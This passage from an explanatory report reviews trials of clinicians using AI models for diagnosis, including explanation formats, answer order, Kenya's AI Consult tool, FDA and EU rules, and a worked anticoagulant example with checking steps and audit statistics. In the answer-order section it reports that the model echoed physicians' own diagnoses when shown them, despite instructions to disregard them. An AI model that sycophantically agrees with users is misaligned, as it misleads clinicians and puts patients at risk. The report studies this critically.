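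| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Matched GPT-4 when it was right | Matched GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.)

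Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was too large to attribute easily to chance. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with little explanation. These figures don't give much support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors.

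Some of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 solved one more case in 20 when prompted to reason step by step, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between those two groups. To remove this advantage, the researchers first used a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning. They then looked only at cases where GPT-4 did equally well or badly in every format. Radiologists scored 94.0% on these with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with little explanation, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. The researchers argue that this second analysis drops the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

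A doctor can reasonably ask for step-by-step reasoning, because it may improve the answer itself with an older model like GPT-4. But the reasoning takes longer to read, averaging 189 words in the study compared with 63 for the shortest format.

The result for the list is more surprising, since doctors write differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one answer too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list seem complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth. The ranking may matter too. In their published example, the first entry is labeled "Best Fit" and the others come with reasons why they are less likely.

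The 63% to 80% figures probably overstate how often the list misled radiologists. They count every match with GPT-4's first diagnosis, including those where the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone. The comparison with the step-by-step version also involves different cases, because the list put a wrong diagnosis first in seven cases and the step-by-step version was wrong in four. In three of the seven, the right diagnosis was further down the list.

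### Explanations for doctors and for the public

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested explanations of AI predictions on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Participants saw photographs of skin with an image model's prediction. Some saw only the prediction and the model's confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

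Members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten. The table shows how its advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
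| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation produced the largest gain and the largest loss. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted another 6.5 when it was wrong. It is therefore better on average if the AI is wrong on fewer than about 42% of images (4.8/11.3). That calculation gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm, even though a missed melanoma is worse for the patient.

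The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, with no medical history. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points and the written explanation by about 18. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but chance could easily explain the difference.

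Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice, because their accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong. This seems to overstate their resistance, since physicians who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. A doctor's score stays the same when she replaces her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, even though she has followed bad advice.

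The study's measure of deference has a similar flaw. It classes people as deferential if all their correct answers came on images where the AI was right. Each physician saw only two or three images where the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 69% to 78% chance of getting all of those wrong. Medical students were more likely than physicians to be classed as deferential on the same task, but that may be because they knew less dermatology.

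The evidence on confidence is more encouraging. The correlation between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. The benefit held even when the AI was wrong. Misleading explanations had the opposite effect on the medical students in Teng and colleagues' trial. Xu told Columbia DBMI that an expert can check an explanation against what she already knows, while for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence".

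The two studies also used different kinds of explanation. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning as it worked toward its own diagnosis. In the skin study, GPT-4V had to justify another model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. An explanation written to justify a predetermined answer gives a doctor less reason to believe that answer, and developers should tell users when an explanation was produced this way.

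### Who answers first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. Some answered before seeing it, while others saw it straight away and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. However, among physicians who saw written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the prediction came first. Random assignment should have balanced the physicians' skill between the two orders, so this comparison is fairer than the one with students. But the study split 153 physicians into eight groups of about 19, so the 19-point gap amounts to roughly four people.

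Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with the reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, in which 70 US physicians worked on written cases with the collaborative version of GPT-4 mentioned earlier. When the AI went first, physicians pasted in the case and read the AI's five diagnoses and seven next steps before answering. When it went second, they wrote their own answers, pasted them in with the case, and then kept or revised them. In both versions, the system could also produce a table showing where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

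Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that chance could explain (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly, they scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (1.1 to 16).

That doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues' concern. The AI alone outscored unaided physicians, so those who relied on it would usually score higher. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong. When the AI went second, working with it raised physicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

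Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over their group's earlier trial, where GPT-4 barely helped, to the new design. The design probably explains part of the improvement, because it made every physician give the model the full case. But only 8% of these physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The 75% baseline also came from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's opinion, so some of their improvement may have come from taking a second look.

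Letting the physician go first had a drawback, because the AI then tended to agree with her, like the sycophantic models described earlier, even though it had been instructed to disregard her answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% when the AI went first.

Software could prevent both problems by recording the doctor's diagnosis, running the model on the case without it, and then showing her both answers. Xu and colleagues' study worked this way when participants answered first, because the image model never received their answers.

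Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's answer has other drawbacks. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. The dermatologists in Küper's study also answered first, and they barely moved towards the AI's rating. The physicians in Everett's study were more willing to change their minds. Of the 43 who answered first, 14 had no further conversation with the AI, but all 14 still revised something.

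Cases took an average of 10.5 minutes when the AI answered first and 11.5 when the physician did, or about 12 among physicians who followed the instructions. Answering first seems worth the extra minute or so for a doctor who is better than the AI at the task or needs to keep her own skills, but the case for it is weaker where the AI is clearly better.

### A check that runs in the background

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, built a tool called AI Consult that also lets the clinician work first. She types her notes into the electronic record as usual, and GPT-4o checks them at key points in the visit. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow mark means it found a moderate concern that she can choose to open. A red mark means it found a serious concern that she has to view before she continues, though she still makes every decision.

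In this design, the model reads the clinician's plan and can point out some of what is missing. Most of the interfaces described above only help clinicians judge what the AI has told them.

Penda and OpenAI compared patient visits handled by clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. At Penda alone, those reductions would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. By the same figures, about 115,000 visits a year would still include a diagnostic error and about 194,000 a treatment error.

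Every clinician who answered a survey about the tool said it had improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. But the gains depended on Penda's efforts to fit the tool into the visit and encourage clinicians to use it, not just on access. With that encouragement, clinicians who could see the tool's alerts ended fewer visits with a red one unresolved. This is a good sign but an ambiguous one, since a clinician can sometimes clear an alert by adding a sentence to the note without changing the treatment. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result.

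The Gates Foundation funded a second study of the tool, and PATH, a global health organisation, sponsored it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. This is the Kenyan trial that critics raised in the debate over autonomous AI. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do, to work with or without a newer version of AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, ReachMD reports.

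The tool improved clinicians' decisions and documentation and lowered spending on antibiotics. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not, a difference that chance could explain.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. If the two groups were about equal in size, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 more, and accounting for each clinician having treated many patients would widen it. If the tool prevented 15% of treatment failures, roughly in line with the fall in errors in the earlier study, the rate would drop from 2.0% to 1.7%. A trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

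Two weeks may also be too short to detect some of the tool's benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says that on any other day she would have missed the sound and sent the child home. If she had, he might have seemed well two weeks later, and the trial's main measure would have recorded no failure. One story can't show how often this happens.

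A model that checks in the background can assess only what the clinician types, so it misses any finding she doesn't record. A green mark may also make her less careful, as happened in the mammography experiment when AI failed to flag a cancer. The results may not carry over to richer countries either, since the tool still needs testing where standards of care are already high, according to the Birmingham announcement.

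### What regulators require

In the United States, a tool's interface helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software for clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from medical equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
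- It supports a clinician's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the clinician independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It recommends that developers meet the last condition by explaining in plain language which patients the tool is for, what data it uses and how it arrives at its recommendations. A tool for urgent decisions is less likely to qualify, because the clinician may not have time to review the explanation. The image tools in the radiology and skin trials would count as devices however well they explained their answers, but a tool that reads typed notes might not.

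The 2022 guidance favoured software that offered several options over software that gave a single recommendation. The revised version relaxes this preference when only one option is clinically appropriate. The radiology trial offers some support for the change, since radiologists most often made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI when it gave them a ranked list.

It is unclear what counts as the basis of a language model's recommendation. The model's chain of thought may not reflect how it reached its answer. If the model cites a guideline and lists the patient's findings that make it apply, the doctor can check both.

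In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. The article doesn't specify an interface, so developers could offer either a standing warning in small print or a traffic light as compliance, though only the traffic light has trial evidence showing that it changes what doctors do.

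These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage of patients. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices.

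Whether American and European medical device rules cover a product depends largely on the purpose for which the company markets it. A general chatbot may therefore fall outside them, even if a doctor asks it the same question she would ask a regulated tool.

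## Setting trust for one question at a time

An ordinary chatbot has no traffic light and doesn't make a doctor answer first, so she has to decide for herself how far to trust each reply. She needs to judge first how good the AI is at this kind of task, and then whether this answer is sound for her patient.

### Who should lead on a task

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose four zones for clinical tasks: human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution. A task's zone depends on whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate at it and whether they make different errors. Two counts show both: how often only the clinician is right and how often only the AI is right. The examples in the table are invented.

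| Only the clinician is right | Only the AI is right | Zone | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Rarely | Human-dominant | Judging whether a patient looks sicker than yesterday |
| Rarely | Often | AI-dominant | Finding interactions in a list of 15 drugs |
| Often | Often | Hybrid review or disagreement resolution | Diagnosing a fever that has lasted three weeks |

The last two zones suit tasks where each side can catch the other's errors, but they differ in the effort they require. In hybrid review, the clinician reviews the AI's work on every case. In disagreement resolution, the clinician and the AI answer separately, and only the cases where they differ get a further test or a specialist's opinion. If both counts are low, the clinician and the AI fail on the same cases, and a second look by either adds little.

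Physicians and models do seem to make different errors in diagnosis. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a 2025 study that used more than 2,000 vignettes, 40,000 differential diagnoses from physicians and answers from five LLMs. Groups that mixed physicians and models beat individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. The researchers combined the answers by simulation, so no doctor had to decide whether to believe a model. In hybrid review a doctor does have to decide, and AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

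The right arrangement can also change within one hospital. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* gives the example of a trauma centre where AI reads chest X-rays first overnight, but doctors read first when teaching residents.

### When nobody knows who is more accurate

Most clinicians know neither count for the question in front of them. Disagreement resolution is then the safest zone to start in, because it doesn't require knowing whether the clinician or the AI is better. The clinician writes down her answer, compares it with the AI's, and settles any difference with a source independent of both, such as a drug label, a test result or a colleague.

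If she keeps a record, she can start to estimate the counts. Suppose she and the AI disagree on 20 of 100 questions, and the AI is right on 12 of them, she is right on five and neither is right on three. That suggests giving the AI more weight on similar questions, though chance could still explain a split of 12 to five. She should also check a few of the 80 answers they agreed on, since both could have made the same mistake.

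A record like this works only for questions that eventually get an answer. Some never do, and the next case is one of them.

### A short answer about an anticoagulant

In an invented example, a 78-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, advanced kidney disease and a recent gastrointestinal bleed. Her doctor asks a chatbot when to restart her anticoagulant. The chatbot's answer is to restart apixaban at 2.5 mg twice daily within seven days, once the bleeding has stopped, and to add a drug that reduces stomach acid.

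Each part of that answer has some support. On whether to restart, the European cardiology guideline recommends an anticoagulant at two points or more on a stroke-risk score, and her age alone gives her two. *Resumption of Direct Oral Anticoagulants After Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Atrial Fibrillation* (Jad Allah, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger studies linked restarting to fewer clots and about half as many deaths. The true benefit is probably smaller, because doctors tended not to restart the drug in their sickest patients.

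Apixaban is also a reasonable choice. It is a direct oral anticoagulant (DOAC), a class that has largely replaced warfarin. Jad Allah and colleagues found a clearly higher risk of rebleeding with only one DOAC, rivaroxaban. A 2024 international kidney guideline recommends DOACs over warfarin for all but the most severe stage of kidney disease, according to *Additional Stroke Risk Factors Beyond the CHA2DS2-VA Score in Non-Valvular Atrial Fibrillation*. Ajmal and Winkelmayer (2025) point out in *Atrial Fibrillation in Advanced CKD* that warfarin is hard to keep at the right level in patients with severe kidney disease. However, the chatbot's answer doesn't mention dialysis. *Oral Anticoagulants in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Fiflis, Aletras and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the net benefit of any anticoagulant is uncertain for patients on dialysis.

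European and US guidance disagree on the apixaban dose, as Sapapsap, Aree and colleagues (2026) explain in *Standard- Versus Reduced-Dose Apixaban and Vitamin K Antagonists*. European advice from 2021 is to give 2.5 mg when creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL/min, and no DOAC at all below 15. The US label sets the dose at 5 mg unless the patient meets at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. The chatbot's 2.5 mg could therefore match the European advice but be half the dose on the US label. When Sapapsap and colleagues pooled the studies, the two doses did not differ significantly in strokes or major bleeding, but the certainty of that evidence was low or very low.

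The timing has the weakest support. According to Jad Allah and colleagues, the 2023 US guideline makes no recommendation on when to restart a DOAC after a gastrointestinal bleed. ACP Gastroenterology Monthly (2022) notes that a joint American and Canadian gastroenterology guideline covers anticoagulants around bleeding, but most of its recommendations are conditional and rest on very low-certainty evidence. The 2018 paper *A practical guide on how to handle patients with bleeding events* cites a European endoscopy society's advice to restart between days 7 and 15, which the society may have revised since.

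Studies of when to restart anticoagulants after a bleed use different cut-offs. Epocrates' *When should antithrombotics be restarted after GI bleeding?* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 21 studies. *Effectiveness and safety of oral anticoagulant therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation* pooled three studies on timing. *Timing of anticoagulation restart after serious bleeding in atrial fibrillation* (Al-Hussainy, Kragholm and colleagues, 2026) followed 10,291 Danish patients after serious bleeds of every kind. *Restart anticoagulants by day 7 after GI bleed, study urges* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on INTERBLEED, a study in nine countries. A hazard ratio (HR) above 1 means the event was more frequent with the earlier restart.

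| Source | Comparison | Rebleeding | Strokes or vascular events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epocrates | Within 7 days or later | 8.4% or 5.7% | 8.2% or 19.6% |
| *Effectiveness and safety of oral anticoagulant therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation* | Within 30 days or later | HR 1.43 | HR 0.90, not significant |
| Al-Hussainy and colleagues | Within 60 days or later | HR 1.21 | HR 0.89, not significant |
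| Calafiore | Days 4 to 30, or not within 60 days | No increase | 63% lower odds |

The chatbot's "within seven days" matches the first row, which is the most favourable to an early restart. That row also includes patients on antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, and only one of its 21 studies was a randomised trial. Timing alone is unlikely to have cut vascular events by more than half, because the two comparisons below that row showed a drop of only about a tenth, which could be due to chance. Sicker patients probably restarted later. The increase in rebleeding seems more believable because it appeared in all three comparisons of early and late restarts.

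In a computer model that Jad Allah and colleagues cite, the best time for apixaban is at about a month, or sooner if the risk of stroke is high. A careful answer would therefore give a range of defensible dates and explain which of the patient's findings favour an earlier or later one.

### Six steps for checking an answer

The doctor can find most of these gaps herself. The evidence for the steps varies, and nobody seems to have tested all six together.

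| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down your own view first | Tested in randomised trials, with mixed results |
| 2. Supply the missing facts | Inferred from studies of models and of the public |
| 3. Ask what would change the answer | Untested |
| 4. Change one decisive fact and one irrelevant fact, and ask again in new sessions | Inferred from altered-question studies of models |
| 5. Check that the sources exist, say what the answer claims and fit this patient | Inferred from studies of unsupported claims |
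| 6. Match the amount of checking to the harm of an error | Untested |

Before she opens the chatbot, the doctor writes down her own view, "restart apixaban at about four weeks, unsure of dose". In the order-of-work trial, working on the case before using the AI didn't make physicians more accurate, but a written view lets her see later whether the AI changed her mind, and why. She should leave it out of the prompt. In the sample of cases that Everett and colleagues examined, the model's recommended next steps included all of the physician's in 52% of cases when it had been given them and 24% when it hadn't. If the AI's answer is already on the screen, she can only try to remember what she thought before.

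**The missing facts.** Her first question contained four facts. The chart has several more that matter. The patient weighs 64 kg, her creatinine is 2.1 mg/dL, and she is not on dialysis. She was taking rivaroxaban when a duodenal ulcer bled ten days ago, and an endoscopist has treated the ulcer. She also takes clopidogrel, an antiplatelet drug, because of a stent from six years ago. The usual formula for a woman's creatinine clearance gives

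$$\frac{(140-78)\times 64}{72 \times 2.1}\times 0.85 \approx 22 \text{ mL/min}$$

Seven days have already passed, so "within seven days" no longer applies. She meets only one of the three US criteria, so the US labelled dose for her is 5 mg, while the European dose is 2.5 mg. The clopidogrel may matter more than the date. In one study that Jad Allah and colleagues reviewed, drugs of its class tripled the risk of rebleeding within 90 days, and they conclude that stopping such a drug did more good than delaying the anticoagulant. A cardiologist would have to agree that she no longer needs it for her old stent. The advice to take an acid-reducing drug is good for her, since *Association between atrial fibrillation and gastrointestinal bleeding* reports that these drugs give the most protection to people who are 75 or over, have bled before or take an antiplatelet drug.

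She should also check whether the new answer restates her facts correctly. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F as having a fever. It corrected itself only after a physician noticed the error and objected.

**What would change the answer.** She then asks which findings would make the model recommend a different drug, dose or date. A good reply would include dialysis, a weight of 60 kg or less, an untreated source of bleeding, another bleed since the endoscopy, and a previous stroke. It might also include infection with *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers, and she may find that nobody has recorded the test result. She can use the reply as a checklist to compare with the chart, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached its advice, because a model can name a decisive fact and still give advice that doesn't take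 it into account.

To test that, she opens a new session and asks for the dose under the US label, with the patient's age changed from 78 to 80. The patient now meets two criteria, so the dose should fall from 5 mg to 2.5 mg. In another new session, she restores the age and adds that the patient's neighbour had a stroke last month. This should not change the advice. If the dose stays the same in the first test, or the restart date becomes earlier in the second, she has a reason to distrust the advice.

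She has to name the US label in her question, because a model following the European advice would correctly give 2.5 mg at both ages. She should also repeat the unaltered question, because the answer may vary between runs even when the facts don't change. Passing both tests shows only that the model used the age and ignored the neighbour, and it could still be wrong about the clopidogrel.

Suppose the answer cites INTERBLEED to support an early restart. The study exists, and Calafiore reports that restarting on days 4 to 7 or days 8 to 30 was linked to fewer cardiovascular events. Restarting within 72 hours was not, so an answer that cites the study for restarting "as soon as possible" misrepresents it. The patient is at day ten, which falls within the second window. But the participants took antiplatelet drugs as well as anticoagulants, and the doctor would need the full paper to see how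 many had advanced kidney disease.

She needs this step even when the answer has references. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of three models, including GPT-5, in which evidence supported only 60% to 65% of the models' claims in medical assessments.

**The harm of an error.** A check is worth making when the chance that it finds an error, multiplied by the harm the error would do, outweighs the time it takes. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) similarly bases the AI's role on a task's risk and complexity. Here an error in either direction could be serious. *Multidisciplinary Expert Guidance for the Management of Severe Bleeding on Oral Anticoagulation* gives a 4% to 10% rate of clots in the 30 days after a bleed on a DOAC, and the rebleeding rates above are of similar size. The drug, dose and date therefore need a full check, while the advice on stomach acid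 needs only a brief one. It is better to set such rules in advance than to rely on extra care at the time, since junior clinicians in the simulated encounters described earlier caught no more errors when the stakes were higher.

After the six steps, the doctor still has no single right date for restarting the anticoagulant, but she has a much better question for the gastroenterologist. The ulcer bled ten days ago and has been treated, apixaban would replace rivaroxaban, and the clopidogrel could stop if the cardiologist agrees. Should the patient restart now or wait until about day 30? The INTERBLEED researchers recommend this kind of discussion between specialties for complex patients, with a clear plan and timeline. The specialists might also consider an option that the chatbot left out, which is to close off the left atrial appendage, the pouch in the heart where clots often form. *Spotlight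 on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines* lists this procedure among its new points, and it could matter if the patient cannot take any anticoagulant.

### Auditing a tool on local questions

The six steps are too slow to use on every question, so a clinic also needs to know how often its tool makes severe errors on the clinic's own patients. Published figures may not apply to them. The *AMA DiMe Phase 1 Landscape Report*, from the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society, warns that performance degrades when systems are used in environments they weren't designed for.

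Suppose the clinic's doctors check 60 answers and find no severe errors. The true rate need not be zero. If each answer has a probability $p$ of containing a severe error, the chance of finding none in $n$ answers is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

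$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 60 answers it gives 3/60, so the clinic can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 5%.

| Answers checked, with no severe errors | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

An audit of 60 answers is still useful for rejecting bad tools. In Wu and colleagues' study, the worst system's advice risked severe harm in 24.6% of cases, and a tool with that rate would almost never give 60 answers without a severe error. Even a tool with the best system's rate, 2.9%, would do so only about 17% of the time. If the doctors find one severe error in 60 answers, the plausible upper limit for the tool's severe error rate rises to about 8%.

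The rule works only if the 60 answers represent the questions clinicians ask. A random sample from the tool's log would meet this condition, unlike a collection of memorable cases. If the sample contains 20 questions each on drugs, diagnosis and referrals, the limit is 5% overall but 14% for drug questions alone. The clinic should also start again when the developer changes the model.

The calculation also assumes that the doctors notice every severe error, which they probably won't. If they catch half, 60 clean answers are compatible with a true severe-error rate of nearly 10%. If they catch only 15.8%, the share of hallucinations that the junior clinicians detected, the limit rises to about 31%. A small audit by a specialist who checks the answers against the sources may therefore be more useful than a large one by busy colleagues reading quickly.

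### Whether checking removes the time saved

Ashoo asks why a doctor would use an AI at all if she has to read the studies, weigh the evidence and reach her own conclusion to know whether its answer is right. For some questions that objection is correct. If researching a question by hand takes 15 minutes, asking the AI takes two and fully checking its answer takes 14, then using the AI with a full check every time adds a minute per question.

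If she fully checks one answer in five and spends two minutes checking each of the others, the average falls to 6.4 minutes (2 + 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 2). The figures are invented, but they show that the saving depends on checking selectively. A brief check will miss some errors, so she should use it only for answers where a mistake would do little harm or would soon be noticed.

Some answers are also much faster to check than to find. The doctor can confirm the anticoagulant's dose in a minute once she knows that the US label has three criteria. She can't confirm the timing that way, because no guideline settles it. Asking can also be useful when it doesn't save time. If the reply had prompted her to question the clopidogrel, it could have been worth a longer consultation.

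### When to leave the AI out

No trial seems to have tested when doctors should avoid asking an AI, so this advice is inference. In an emergency with a known first step, the doctor should take that step before asking. For example, a confused patient on insulin needs a glucose reading first.

A drug label, a formulary or the hospital's antibiotic policy is usually a better source than an AI for a single fact, because the doctor would have to open it anyway to check the AI's answer. If the answer depends on something nobody has checked, such as whether the patient's stools are still black, she should go and look. She should call a specialist instead of asking the AI when an error could be serious and she would not be able to recognise it, or when the only available tool is a public chatbot and she can't ask the question without identifying the patient.

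Some decisions depend on what the patient wants. The woman with the ulcer may fear a disabling stroke more than another bleed, or the reverse. Because the defensible restart dates are weeks apart, her preference could determine the date. A chatbot can help her doctor explain the two risks in plain words, but the doctor has to ask her which one worries her more.
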